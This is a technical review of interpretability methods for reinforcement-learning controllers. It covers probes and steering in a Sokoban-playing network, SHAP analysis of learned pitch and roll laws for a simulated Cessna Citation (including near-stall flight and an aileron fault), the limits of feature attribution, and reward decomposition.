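Later evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper concludes that its results lean against Rudin's view but do not settle the matter. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which interpretable models were slightly less accurate, and a study of public policy decisions, which found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and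 found that those designed to use few terms were significantly slower.

The interpretable model in the AUC comparison was additive, meaning it adds up a separate curve for each input. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such models perform worse when complicated interactions between inputs dominate the data, though they remain competitive on tables of data, especially small ones. An additive model could not reproduce the two-neuron controller, because no sum of one curve for e and one for α can produce a correction whose direction depends on α.

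All of this evidence comes from prediction, not control. Pitch control resembles Rudin's favourable case in that it has a few inputs with a physical meaning. But a controller's errors change the states it encounters next, so a small loss of accuracy on recorded data could be harmless or could start an oscillation. The need for a complex network is therefore an assumption to test for each task, and van Zijl's linear result is evidence against it for pitch control in calm flight. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a strict rule that Rudin proposed for high-stakes decisions: anyone who wants to use a black box must first prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Rudin's milder proposal, that developers report how well interpretable methods did on the same task, would be much easier to apply to a flight controller.

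### Decoding a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can also keep the opaque network and try to work out what happens inside it. Some of the most detailed work of this kind in reinforcement learning is on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a version with 1.29 million parameters, about 26,000 times as many as the Citation's actor.

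*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for plans in such a network. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers. One set of probes read the 32 numbers at a single square and predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another set did the same for the player's path. Both sets did far better than probes that were given only the board, so the network must have computed something about its future moves.

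To find out whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues changed it. They rotated and reflected 25 designs to make 200 levels in which the player had a short route and a long one, and built another 200 in which a box had two such routes. Then they added the probes' weights to the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and the long one as planned. When they did this in the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases and the box did in 80.6%. When they added random weights instead, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

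A probe can also find information that has little influence on behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe for the player's direction that scored 72 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. But when they changed the signal the probe read, the player's moves changed to match in only 7% of cases. For the direction of the boxes, the probe scored 86, and changing the signal worked in 49% of cases. An engineer who found a signal tracking the angle of attack inside a flight controller would have to make the same check before concluding that the controller uses it to move the elevator.

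Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then studied the weights of the same network. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and concluded that 59 of them hold planned paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

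They then traced how the weights build a plan. Small groups of weights extend a path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a blocked path and erase it. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one dominates. Using this account, they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same mechanisms in four networks trained from other random starting points, so a mechanism can recur even if the individual weights differ.

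The decoding also showed that the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a path's length, even though the training reward penalizes every step. The network takes whichever path connects first, which is usually the shortest, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. A certifier would want to know about this behavior, but ordinary test levels might never expose it.

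Still, the account is incomplete, because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels and their labels for the others are approximate. Their interpretation has also changed. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not weigh several plans against each other, but a year later they described how it chooses between competing paths.

### What a flight controller would need

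Sokoban suits this work because each channel can be read as a map of the board and there are only four moves to explain. Controllers with continuous outputs have received less attention. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that there has been relatively little such work in robotics, and *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) still describes the inner decision process of walking and running policies as a black box.

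The main difference is that a flight controller must set how far the elevator moves. A Sokoban agent chooses "push right" whenever it scores higher than the other three moves, by any margin. A certifier who saw a neuron labelled "nose too high" still couldn't tell whether the elevator would move by half a degree or by five, which can decide whether the aircraft settles or oscillates. The decoding would have to give the sign and size of each gain and the range of states in which it holds. An intervention would count as a success only if the elevator moved by the predicted amount.

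A certifier would also need a limit, in degrees, on how far the unexplained part of the network could move an aircraft's elevator in any state the aircraft might reach. In a game, it may be acceptable that the channels outside the plan account for a 10.5% drop in solved puzzles. For an aircraft, an average like this could hide a rare state in which the unexplained neurons push the elevator hard in the wrong direction.

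This can be done for the Citation's actor near trim, where sums of products give the four gains and the cubic formula bounds the error. It is harder with two hidden layers, because errors from the first layer pass through the second and the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

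## Can attribution methods show what the controller has learned?

An engineer can also use attribution methods, which show how much each input contributed to a particular elevator command without examining the inside of the network. These methods are post-hoc, which means they explain a finished network and don't change it. Van Zijl considered two of them, LIME and SHAP, for the Citation's controller. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs at random points around one state, and its results can vary from run to run. SHAP takes longer to compute, but its contributions always add up to the network's output. Van Zijl chose SHAP for its accuracy.

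### Dividing an elevator command among the inputs

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players who produce a result together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and one has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, but no party can pass one alone, so each gets a third of the credit despite the difference in size.

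To find a player's credit, let the players join one at a time, note how much the result changes when player i joins, and average this over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that doesn't include i. Here n is the number of players, |C| is the size of the group, and v(C) is the result the group achieves by itself. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of C join before i. φᵢ is called the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that the credits add up to the total and that a player who never makes a difference gets nothing.

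In SHAP the players are the inputs and the result is the network's output. A network can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of recorded states, the background samples, and averages the outputs. With every input missing, this gives the average output over the background, known as the base value φ₀. The output for a state x is then

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

The two-neuron controller from the previous section, u = tanh(2e + α) − tanh(e − α), is small enough to work through by hand. Take the state e = α = 1, and let the background be the single state e = α = 0, where the output is zero. Setting only e to 1 gives an output of 0.202, setting only α to 1 gives 1.523, and setting both gives 0.995.

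| Order of joining | Added by e | Added by α |
|---|---|---|
| e, then α | 0.202 | 0.793 |
| α, then e | −0.528 | 1.523 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.163 | 1.158 |

The two averages add up to 0.995, as they should. The pitch-rate error's share is small and negative because the error raises the command in one order and lowers it more in the other.

Van Zijl did the same for a single instant near the end of the pitch controller's training. The base value was 0.184 degrees (the thesis's text has 0.181). The pitch rate contributed −0.476, the pitch angle +0.284, the angle of attack −0.062 and the pitch-rate error +0.046. The total is −0.024 degrees, so the elevator was almost exactly at its trim setting of −2.49 degrees. The pitch rate lowered the command by almost half a degree, and the base value and the pitch angle together raised it by about as much. Someone who saw only the output would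 miss this and conclude that the controller was doing nothing.

All of these numbers are relative to the background, which here came from the last 20 seconds of training. The pitch rate's contribution of −0.476 degrees, for example, would change if the background came from a different 20 seconds.

### Why the weights have to stand still

SHAP runs one copy of the network on hundreds of recorded states and compares the outputs. IDHP changes its weights up to fifty times a second, so no single network produced the recorded commands, and a difference between two of them could come from the inputs or from learning in between. Van Zijl therefore devised constant weight segment detection, which looks for stretches of flight in which the weights barely moved:

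1. Record all the actor's weights throughout the flight. The analysis takes place afterwards, because the next step needs the complete record.
2. Take the difference between the largest and smallest weight in the record and multiply it by a tolerance, here 5%. If the weights ranged from −0.4 to 1.2, the allowance would be 0.08.
3. Place a border at the start of the flight and note the weights there.
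4. Move forward until any one weight differs from its value at the last border by more than the allowance. Place a new border there and carry on from it.
5. Discard every segment shorter than a minimum length, here 200 samples, or four seconds.
6. Copy the weights from the middle of each remaining segment into a frozen network, and use that network for all the segment's SHAP values.

The engineer can also set a maximum length, which cuts long segments into shorter ones.

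In the 270-second flight, this gave eight segments for the pitch controller, covering 77.22% of the samples, and sixteen for the roll and yaw controller, covering 68.44%. That leaves about 62 seconds of pitch control and 85 seconds of roll and yaw control without an explanation. Some weight was changing fastest in those seconds, which are probably the ones a certifier would most want explained.

The allowance, which van Zijl set by trial and error, is also a rough measure of which weight changes matter. It is the same for every weight, so in the example above a weight of 0.05 could change sign within a segment that counts as constant. Conversely, many weight changes have almost no effect on the control law. Van Zijl found two neighbouring segments with different weights but the same law. For the roll and yaw controller, a change in weights that lead only to the rudder also ends a segment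 for the ailerons, even if their law has not changed. Van Zijl suggests leaving such weights out, which would raise the coverage.

Shorter segments don't solve the problem. When van Zijl forced every segment to last 20 samples, or 0.4 seconds, coverage rose to 99.56%, but this produced 640 segments, each with its own control law, which is too many for anyone to read. A close look at the elevator also still showed small errors within the segments.

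### The law that the Citation's controller learned

For each segment van Zijl plotted every input against its SHAP value. The points fell on straight lines for the elevator, the ailerons and the rudder, although the networks are able to compute curves. This is a stronger finding than it may seem. The SHAP values add up to the output, so if each one depends on its own input in a straight line, the frozen network is itself linear at those recorded states, and the slopes of the lines are its gains. Averaged over the segments, the elevator's law is

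u = −0.408q − 0.137α + 0.054θ + 0.746(q − c)

where u is in degrees from trim and c is the commanded pitch rate. The law has no constant term because a network without biases gives zero when all its inputs are zero. Van Zijl later flew the simulated aircraft with this law in place of the network.

The first gain looks alarming, since it means that a rising nose gets elevator that pushes it up further. But the pitch rate also appears in the last term, and collecting the two gives

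u = 0.338q − 0.746c − 0.137α + 0.054θ

so the overall response to pitch rate does oppose the motion. When the aircraft tracks the command perfectly, the last term of the original law vanishes and −0.408q remains. Van Zijl's explanation is that the aircraft's natural damping resists pitching, and the controller holds some elevator to overcome it. That is what a pilot does when holding a steady pull-up, so the gain is sensible.

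The rudder's gains are less reassuring. The lateral controller's task includes keeping the sideslip angle (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side) at zero, and the reward weights the squared sideslip error a hundred times as heavily as the squared roll-rate error. Yet the rudder's combined gain for sideslip is only −0.008. If that gain stayed the same, a gust that caused 5 degrees of sideslip would directly move the rudder by only 0.04 degrees. Van Zijl concludes that the other inputs must be more effective at cancelling sideslip. They were in this flight, where sideslip stayed within a fraction of a degree, but there were no gusts to test whether they could cancel a larger disturbance.

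To check the explanations, van Zijl compared the real elevator deflection with the output of the frozen network, the sum of the SHAP values and the linear law. The last three matched one another exactly but differed somewhat from the real deflection. The SHAP method guarantees that its values match the frozen network, so only the match with the linear law is evidence for the explanations. The difference from the real deflection must come from holding the weights constant, since the real network went on learning.

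### Near the stall

Calm flight is the easiest case for a linear law. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same kind of controller where the aircraft's response is strongly nonlinear. In two manoeuvres the simulated Citation followed a wave in pitch rate at 56 or 58 metres per second, just above its stall speed of about 55, below which the wings lose much of their lift. In a third it followed a wave in roll rate while flying with 13 degrees of sideslip. At 14 degrees the aircraft would have needed more rudder than it has, but the controller kept commanding it, and some of the controller's weights grew without settling.

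Training took between 500 and 1,000 seconds, compared with about 60 in normal flight. On the slower of the two pitch manoeuvres, training failed about half the time, and lowering the actor's learning rate didn't noticeably help. Some of the failures may be due to the lack of a separate target critic, which had prevented failures in tests by Heyer and colleagues. On the faster manoeuvre, the aircraft stalled several times and recovered. A simple conventional controller recovered about as well, so De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen attribute the recoveries to the aircraft's natural stability. The controller became unstable near the end of that run, and they chose to analyse a segment that ended before this happened.

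They accepted a segment if no weight varied by more than 10% of the largest weight in that segment, a limit they call rather arbitrary. The SHAP plots again showed straight lines, even for the segment that included stalls. They then rebuilt the control law from the slopes, fed it the recorded states, and compared its commands with the real ones.

For the roll manoeuvre, the rebuilt law was very close to the real one. For the faster pitch manoeuvre, its curve had the right shape, but the values were wrong except around the stall recoveries. For the slower pitch manoeuvre, the real elevator moved at two frequencies, and the rebuilt law reproduced only one. The plots looked as tidy as in calm flight, but the law they suggested was not the one the controller had used.

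To find out why, De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen cut the segments into shorter pieces. When they split the faster manoeuvre into ten, the lines within each piece were nearly straight, but their slopes changed from piece to piece, especially for angle of attack and pitch angle. Some lines curved slightly during the stall recoveries, above an angle of attack of about 12.5 degrees. When they split a single 20-second cycle of the slower manoeuvre into six, the missing frequency largely reappeared. They conclude that the controller continuously adjusts a simple linear law instead of learning one complicated law, and they compare this to extreme gain scheduling.

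The weights in the two pitch segments had varied by 7.8% and 7.2%. These small changes matter because the weights multiply large inputs. If the gain for pitch angle changes by 0.05, the elevator moves by 0.1 degrees at a pitch angle of 2 degrees and by 1 degree at 20 degrees.

The rebuilt law may have a further source of error. Like van Zijl, they left out the constant term because the network gives zero when all inputs are zero. That is valid only if the same straight line continues all the way to zero, and near the stall the angle of attack never comes close to zero. In the two-neuron example, the slope at e = 1 and α = 0 is −0.28, so a line through zero with that slope gives −0.28, but the true output is +0.20. The improvement after cutting the segments supports their explanation that the changing weights caused the error, but it doesn't rule out that the missing constant term contributed.

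"The law is linear" therefore means something different to a certifier in calm flight than near the stall. In calm flight, one set of gains describes most of what the elevator does. Near the stall, each set describes the elevator's behavior for only a few seconds, so the certifier would also need to know how far and how fast the gains can change.

### A positive value does not mean a positive gain

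*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive SHAP value does not, in general, mean that increasing the input would increase the output. In the two-neuron controller, at e = 1 and α = 0 with the background at zero, the error's SHAP value is +0.20, but raising the error to 1.1 lowers the elevator command from 0.20 to 0.18. The SHAP value compares the present output with the background and does not measure how the output would change if the error increased. With a background of e = 0.5, the value for the same state becomes −0.10.

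Their main theorem goes further, covering every attribution method whose contributions add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline output, and which treats each input separately when the inputs don't interact. SHAP meets both conditions. Suppose an engineer uses one such attribution to decide whether a network's output rises or falls as an input increases near a given state. In the worst case, the engineer's chances of recognising a rising output and a falling one add up to no more than 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

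The proof constructs a network that behaves in any chosen way near the state and still receives any chosen SHAP value, by adjusting the network's output far away, among the background states. A network whose output rises near the state can therefore receive the same SHAP value as one whose output falls. The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to allow such adjustments. A network with ten hidden neurons doesn't strictly qualify, but SHAP values can be misleading for much simpler models too. For the curves f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random and a suitable background, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 was wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

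Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets. They changed each input slightly and checked whether the attributions had predicted the change in output. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, simpler local methods such as LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better. No method did well on images.

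How much of this applies to the Citation? If the law is linear, the SHAP value of an input is

φᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where aᵢ is the gain and x̄ᵢ is the input's average over the background. The sign of one value can still mislead, because it flips when the input drops below its average. But the slope of the plot is aᵢ whatever the background, and the Delft studies relied on slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves note that these methods recover linear models exactly. Their theorem is thus no objection to the elevator law in calm flight. It would be one to any claim about how the same network behaves in states outside the recorded flight, where nobody has checked that the law is linear.

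For a small network with known weights there is an even more direct way to get the gains. The slope of the elevator command with respect to input i is

∂u/∂xᵢ = S(1 − o²) × Σ vⱼwᵢⱼ(1 − hⱼ²)

Here hⱼ is the output of hidden neuron j, wᵢⱼ and vⱼ are the weights into and out of it, o is the output neuron's value before scaling, and S is the scale. IDHP already computes this slope at every step to train its critic. Saving it would have given the gains at all 13,500 steps of the flight, using the weights at each step, so no part of the flight would have been left out because its weights were changing. However, a slope only describes how the controller responds very close to one state. To cover a wider range, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model reacts to a small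 change in any of ten inputs, assuming a known limit on how steep the model can be. With 50 weights, 20,000 runs take about a million multiplications, which is trivial for a computer.

### Problems that remain when the law is linear

Under the formula φᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), an input that never changes is always at its average, so its SHAP value is zero whatever its gain. In the sideslip manoeuvre, the commanded sideslip was fixed at 13 degrees and its SHAP value was zero throughout. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen took this as a sign that the controller ignores the command and relies on the measured sideslip alone, but the value would have been zero even if the controller used the command. Their rebuilt roll law is better evidence that the controller ignores it, since a sizeable gain multiplied by 13 degrees would have shifted the whole curve away from the real one.

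Importance rankings have a milder form of the same problem. Van Zijl ranks inputs by the range of their SHAP values, which makes pitch rate the most important input to the elevator and pitch-rate error the second, although the error has the larger gain. The error ranks lower because the controller tracks well and keeps it small. A change of 2 degrees per second in pitch rate moves the elevator by 0.82 degrees, while a change of 0.4 degrees per second in the error moves it by 0.30. In an upset the error would be large and the order could reverse. Van Zijl proposes using such rankings to choose which sensors a small drone can do without, but rankings based on calm flight might lead an engineer to remove an input that the drone needs only in an emergency.

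Attribution can also mislead when two inputs carry the same information. The roll and yaw controller receives both the sideslip angle and the difference between that angle and its commanded value. The command was always zero, so the two inputs were identical and only the sum of their gains affected the flight. A controller with gains of −0.007 and −0.001 would fly exactly like one with gains of +5 and −5.008, but in the second, both inputs would seem to dominate the rudder.

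*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalizes this with a machine-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are strongly correlated. The sideslip example suggests why. If two equally good controllers split a gain differently, a faithful ranking has to differ between them. A ranking can still be correct for one frozen controller, so the result matters mainly to a developer who retrains the controller and wants to reuse the old explanation.

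SHAP users can fill in missing inputs in two ways, and correlated inputs cause problems for both. The first draws the missing values independently of the known ones, which produces states that no aircraft could be in, a weakness Van Zijl lists. The second, which Beechey and colleagues also describe, draws only values that fit the known ones, but it can give credit to an input the network ignores. If a network used the first copy of the sideslip angle and ignored the second, each would get half the credit, because knowing either one reveals the other. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier papers that found this version gave large attributions to completely irrelevant inputs.

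### When the law is curved

Van Zijl's preliminary work shows that SHAP can still be useful when the relationships it plots are not linear. The task was a simulated moon landing, and the network had eight inputs and hidden layers of 128 neurons. The plots showed that when the lander was high up and to the left of the landing pad, its altitude pushed the command towards a turn that would carry it further away. Van Zijl saw the same strange turns in the simulated landings. SHAP had identified altitude as the input behind them, but van Zijl couldn't tell whether the behaviour was a fault or served some purpose.

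SHAP values also varied there for inputs that stayed constant, such as whether a leg was touching the ground, because the effect of these inputs depended on the others. In the two-neuron controller, an error of 1 has a SHAP value of +0.20 when α = 0 and −0.16 when α = 1. On a plot of one input against its SHAP value, this appears as vertical scatter. The scatter is a useful sign that no single gain exists for that input, but it doesn't give the engineer a control law to use instead.

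Several of these difficulties arise together in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for three-axis robust attitude control* (Yue, Huo and colleagues, 2026). Yue and colleagues trained controllers for a flying wing, a tailless aircraft whose pitching, rolling and yawing strongly affect one another. They used proximal policy optimization, a common actor-critic method, and trained a separate network for each axis in turn. In simulation, the controllers tracked commands quickly and precisely, even in severe turbulence. To explain the controllers, they used Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only a network's inputs and outputs. They plotted each input's contribution over time and used flight dynamics to interpret the plots, aiming to identify how the networks control the aircraft, how they compensate for disturbances and what makes them robust.

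The design makes those contributions harder to interpret than the Citation's. Yue and colleagues gave the networks earlier measurements as additional inputs to compensate for the delay in the actuators. Consecutive measurements of the same quantity are usually similar, so the way SHAP divides credit between them may mean little. The networks also receive states from the other axes, and the reward encourages a control law made of several pieces, so a contribution recorded within one piece is a poor guide to the next. Rebuilding the commands from the explanation, as de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen did, would be a particularly valuable check for such a controller.

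### Explaining the command or the result

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) make a different criticism in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete, and that researchers had neglected to explain how well an agent performs. Their later paper separates three things one might explain: behaviour (the action the agent takes), outcomes (what follows from that action, such as the return), and predictions (the agent's estimates of those outcomes). The Delft studies explain behaviour.

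In a feedback loop, an input can contribute to an action without improving the outcome. At the instant described above, the pitch angle contributed 0.28 degrees of elevator, but the aircraft wouldn't necessarily track worse without that input. If its contribution disappeared, the pitch-rate error would grow, and the controller would respond to the error a fiftieth of a second later. To explain the outcome, Beechey and colleagues compare the expected return when the agent has different subsets of its inputs, and use Shapley's formula to divide the difference among the inputs. This would help a certifier work out how much performance depends on each sensor.

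Explaining an outcome takes more computation than explaining a command, however. Exact Shapley values require evaluating every subset of the inputs, and there are 16 subsets for four inputs and 512 for nine. Each evaluation takes one run of the network for a command, but one or more simulated flights for a return. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores ways to approximate the values. The objection of Bilodeau and colleagues also still applies. The values for an outcome are shares of a difference from a baseline, so a positive share doesn't guarantee that slightly increasing the input would improve the flight.

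### Would an engineer read the plots correctly?

Van Zijl wrote the explanations for control experts but didn't test them on any, and names this as a limitation. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen had a similar audience in mind, but checked their laws against recorded deflections, not with readers. The two Delft studies therefore show that SHAP can recover a control law, but not whether it helps an engineer understand one.

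The two studies also give a reason to doubt attribution methods. Van Zijl describes the elevator's response to pitch rate, taken by itself, as destabilizing, while de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen describe it as stabilizing. The conditions were different, but much of the contradiction comes from the choice of inputs. Van Zijl plotted pitch rate and pitch-rate error, while de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen plotted pitch rate and commanded pitch rate. Rewritten in terms of the second pair, van Zijl's law has a gain of +0.338 for pitch rate and −0.746 for the command, the same signs that de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen found. An engineer who saw only one set of plots could easily misjudge whether the controller resists a rising nose.

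For future experiments, van Zijl suggests asking people how much they trust a model before and after they see an explanation. Trust is a doubtful measure, because the straight lines from the near-stall flights would probably have increased it even though they implied the wrong control law. Experimenters would learn more by giving engineers the plots and a new flight state and asking them to predict the elevator deflection, or by reversing the sign of one gain and seeing whether the engineers notice.

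## Can anyone tell why the controller learned that law?

The gains recovered with SHAP show what the Citation's controller does, but Van Zijl concedes that they don't explain why it learned to do so. The actor holds the control law, but the critic and the incremental model determine the actor's weights, and the SHAP analysis leaves both out.

The thesis does give reasons for many of the gains, such as the natural damping that the elevator has to overcome. But these reasons come from van Zijl's own knowledge of flight dynamics, and they explain why a gain is useful, not what caused the controller to learn it. A useful gain could have been left over by chance from an early wrong estimate. Where flight dynamics suggests no reason, the method provides no other way to find one. For example, the ailerons' gain for roll angle switched between positive and negative during the flight, and van Zijl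 lists the cause as unknown.

An engineer who knows the gains can predict the next elevator deflection. To predict which gains the controller will have after a fault, the engineer also has to know how it learns.

### A broken aileron changes the rudder

Van Zijl repeated the 270-second flight with an aileron fault. From 67 seconds on, the simulation passed only a fraction of each aileron command to the aircraft. The thesis is inconsistent about that fraction. It is 0.25 in the text, a loss of 75%, but the figure captions describe the ailerons as "25% less effective", which would mean a fraction of 0.75.

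The results fit the text better. To roll the aircraft as before, the controller would have to command four times as much aileron with a multiplier of 0.25, but only a third more with 0.75. In the plots, the scale for the inputs' contributions to the aileron command grew about fourfold, from about ±0.5 degrees to about ±2 degrees. Larger roll-rate errors after the fault may account for part of that growth, so the match isn't conclusive.

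About 50 seconds after the fault, the roll rate closely followed its command again. The ailerons were then moving about as much as before, so in theory the rudder could have kept its old law. But the rudder's gains for roll rate, roll angle and roll-rate error also became steeper. In the last 100 seconds, the sideslip angle peaked at about 0.5 degrees, compared with 0.1 in the undamaged aircraft. Van Zijl was not sure that the rudder would ever improve.

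According to the thesis, the likely reason is that the ailerons and the rudder share the actor's hidden neurons. In a simple example with one shared neuron, the weight from roll rate to the neuron is 0.5, the weight from the neuron to the ailerons is 0.5, and the weight from the neuron to the rudder is −0.1. For small signals, the ailerons' gain is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the rudder's is 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. After the fault, the ailerons need a gain of 1. Backpropagation adjusts both weights on the path to the ailerons, and because they start out equal, they grow equally until each is 1. The weight to the rudder hasn't changed, but the rudder's gain has doubled to 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1. The rudder's learning could correct this by halving the weight from the neuron to the rudder, but it is slow. In the original training, sideslip took about 90 seconds to settle, while roll rate took 15.

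Van Zijl suggests giving the ailerons and the rudder separate networks. That would remove the shared neurons, but the fault could also have reached the rudder in other ways through the update equations. The rudder also rolls the aircraft a little, so while the roll rate was off target, the roll-rate error helped to set the rudder's weights. The controller may simply have learned to roll with the rudder, even though this increases sideslip. The incremental model could also have played a part. It divides each prediction error between its aileron and rudder entries according to how much each surface moved, so the sudden loss of aileron power could have temporarily distorted the estimated effect of the rudder. Separate actors that shared a model and a critic would still have both problems. Repeating the flight with a divided hidden layer would show how much the shared neurons matter.

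### Watching the critic and the model

The most direct way to look for causes is to record the other parts while they learn. Van Zijl plotted the matrices F and G and the weights of both networks throughout training. Most matrix entries settled after about 15 seconds, and the weights after about 40. The entries for sideslip and rudder took longer. Van Zijl, like Heyer and colleagues, attributes this partly to the lack of a test wave in the rudder command. This would explain why sideslip improved so late. An engineer could test this causal explanation by adding a wave to the rudder command and training again.

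A second attempt was less successful. Van Zijl cut the flight into two-second windows and calculated the elevator's gains in each one. The gains for pitch rate and pitch-rate error stayed fairly steady, but those for angle of attack and pitch angle drifted. Airspeed could explain the drift, because it changes the elevator's effect and the actor doesn't measure it. A plot suggested that airspeed and the gain for angle of attack were related, but the gain tended to change first, which is the wrong order if airspeed is the cause. Van Zijl did not settle what caused the drift.

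A better answer is hard to give because the controller's parts train one another. A wrong slope from the critic may come from a bad estimate in the model, which may come from a manoeuvre with too little elevator movement, which the actor chose. A complete record of the 13,500 steps would fit easily on any computer, since the pitch controller updates 218 numbers per step, or about 2.9 million in total. But a plot of that record shows at best the order in which such errors occurred. It can also make a faulty part appear to work correctly, as in the earlier one-weight example, where a wrong sign in the model moved the critic closer to its correct value.

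An engineer with a simulator can go further and change one part at a time. For example, they could rerun the aileron fault with the true values of F and G instead of the estimates to test whether the model caused the rudder's new law. If the rudder's gains still became steeper, something else would be the cause. Van Zijl recommends that future research look for explanations in the critic and the model, but doesn't propose a method.

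### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition explains a choice by the goals it serves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022) applied it to a simplified, linear simulation of a Cessna Citation 500. The controller had to follow a commanded pitch angle, keep the passengers comfortable and stay above 1,900 metres. Twenty times a second, it chose whether to move the elevator by −0.1 degrees, leave it alone or move it by +0.1 degrees.

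Each goal had its own reward. The tracking reward fell in proportion to the pitch error, down to −1 at 30 degrees. The comfort reward was −0.3 when the load factor (the force that presses passengers into their seats, in multiples of their weight) was outside the range 0.7 to 1.3, and zero otherwise. The altitude reward was −0.6 below 1,900 metres and zero above. Lemos multiplied all three by ten above 1,915 metres, because training was otherwise unstable.

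A separate network learned to predict the future return from each reward. These predictions, written Q, are for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Q_tracking(s, a) + Q_comfort(s, a) + Q_altitude(s, a)

The controller takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred one action to another, the engineer subtracts their predictions goal by goal. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

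| | Tracking | Comfort | Altitude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the elevator alone | −20 | −1 | 0 | −21 |
| Lower the nose faster | −18 | −4 | 0 | −22 |
| Difference | −2 | +3 | 0 | +1 |

Leaving the elevator alone scores 2 points lower on tracking but 3 points higher on comfort, so its total is 1 point higher. The controller uses these same numbers to choose, so this explanation can't be wrong about how it weighed the actions, as an explanation from a second method could be.

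Lemos found a real case of this kind 2.5 seconds into a simulated flight. The aircraft was pitching down towards its target with the load factor already at 0.7. Lowering the nose faster would have improved tracking, but the predicted loss of comfort outweighed the gain, so the controller did not move the elevator. In a second flight, the commanded pitch angle would have taken the aircraft below 1,900 metres. At 18.6 seconds, the altitude prediction favoured raising the nose, but tracking still outweighed it. Two seconds later, the altitude prediction had grown enough to outweigh tracking, and the controller began to pull up.

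Other explanations exposed mistakes. At 12 seconds in the first flight, the load factor was about 1, far from either limit, yet the comfort prediction determined the action and the aircraft briefly drifted off its target. An ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a single prediction for the total reward, drifted in the same way, but its prediction didn't show why. At 4.2 seconds, the altitude prediction favoured the action that would take the aircraft closer to the limit. This prediction was too small to affect the choice, but Lemos found that such counterintuitive predictions were common when the aircraft was far above the limit. One suggested remedy is a reward that changes gradually instead of jumping at the limit.

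Reading thousands of these comparisons would be tedious, so Lemos also devised a summary for longer stretches of flight. For each state, it finds the smallest set of goals whose advantages together outweigh all the disadvantages of the chosen action, and counts how often each goal appears in such a set. Near the end of the second flight, comfort appeared often even though the load factor was well within its limits. Lemos took this as a sign that the controller hadn't fully learned the task.

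In 25 training runs of each method, the decomposed controller ended with the same average reward as the ordinary DQN but took almost three times as long to train. It is also much larger than van Zijl's actor. Its three networks each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons, for a total of about 104,000 weights and biases. So reward decomposition can explain a choice without making the networks behind it any easier to understand.

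It also leaves part of the "why" unanswered. An engineer learns that a faulty comfort prediction caused the drift at 12 seconds, but not what in training made the prediction faulty.

The method would be useless for van Zijl's pitch controller, because that controller's reward has only one part, the tracking error. The roll and yaw controller's reward has two parts, for roll rate and sideslip, but the method Lemos used works only for controllers that choose from a list of actions by comparing their values. It doesn't cover designs with an actor, and Lemos calls this an important gap because most learned flight controllers have an actor.

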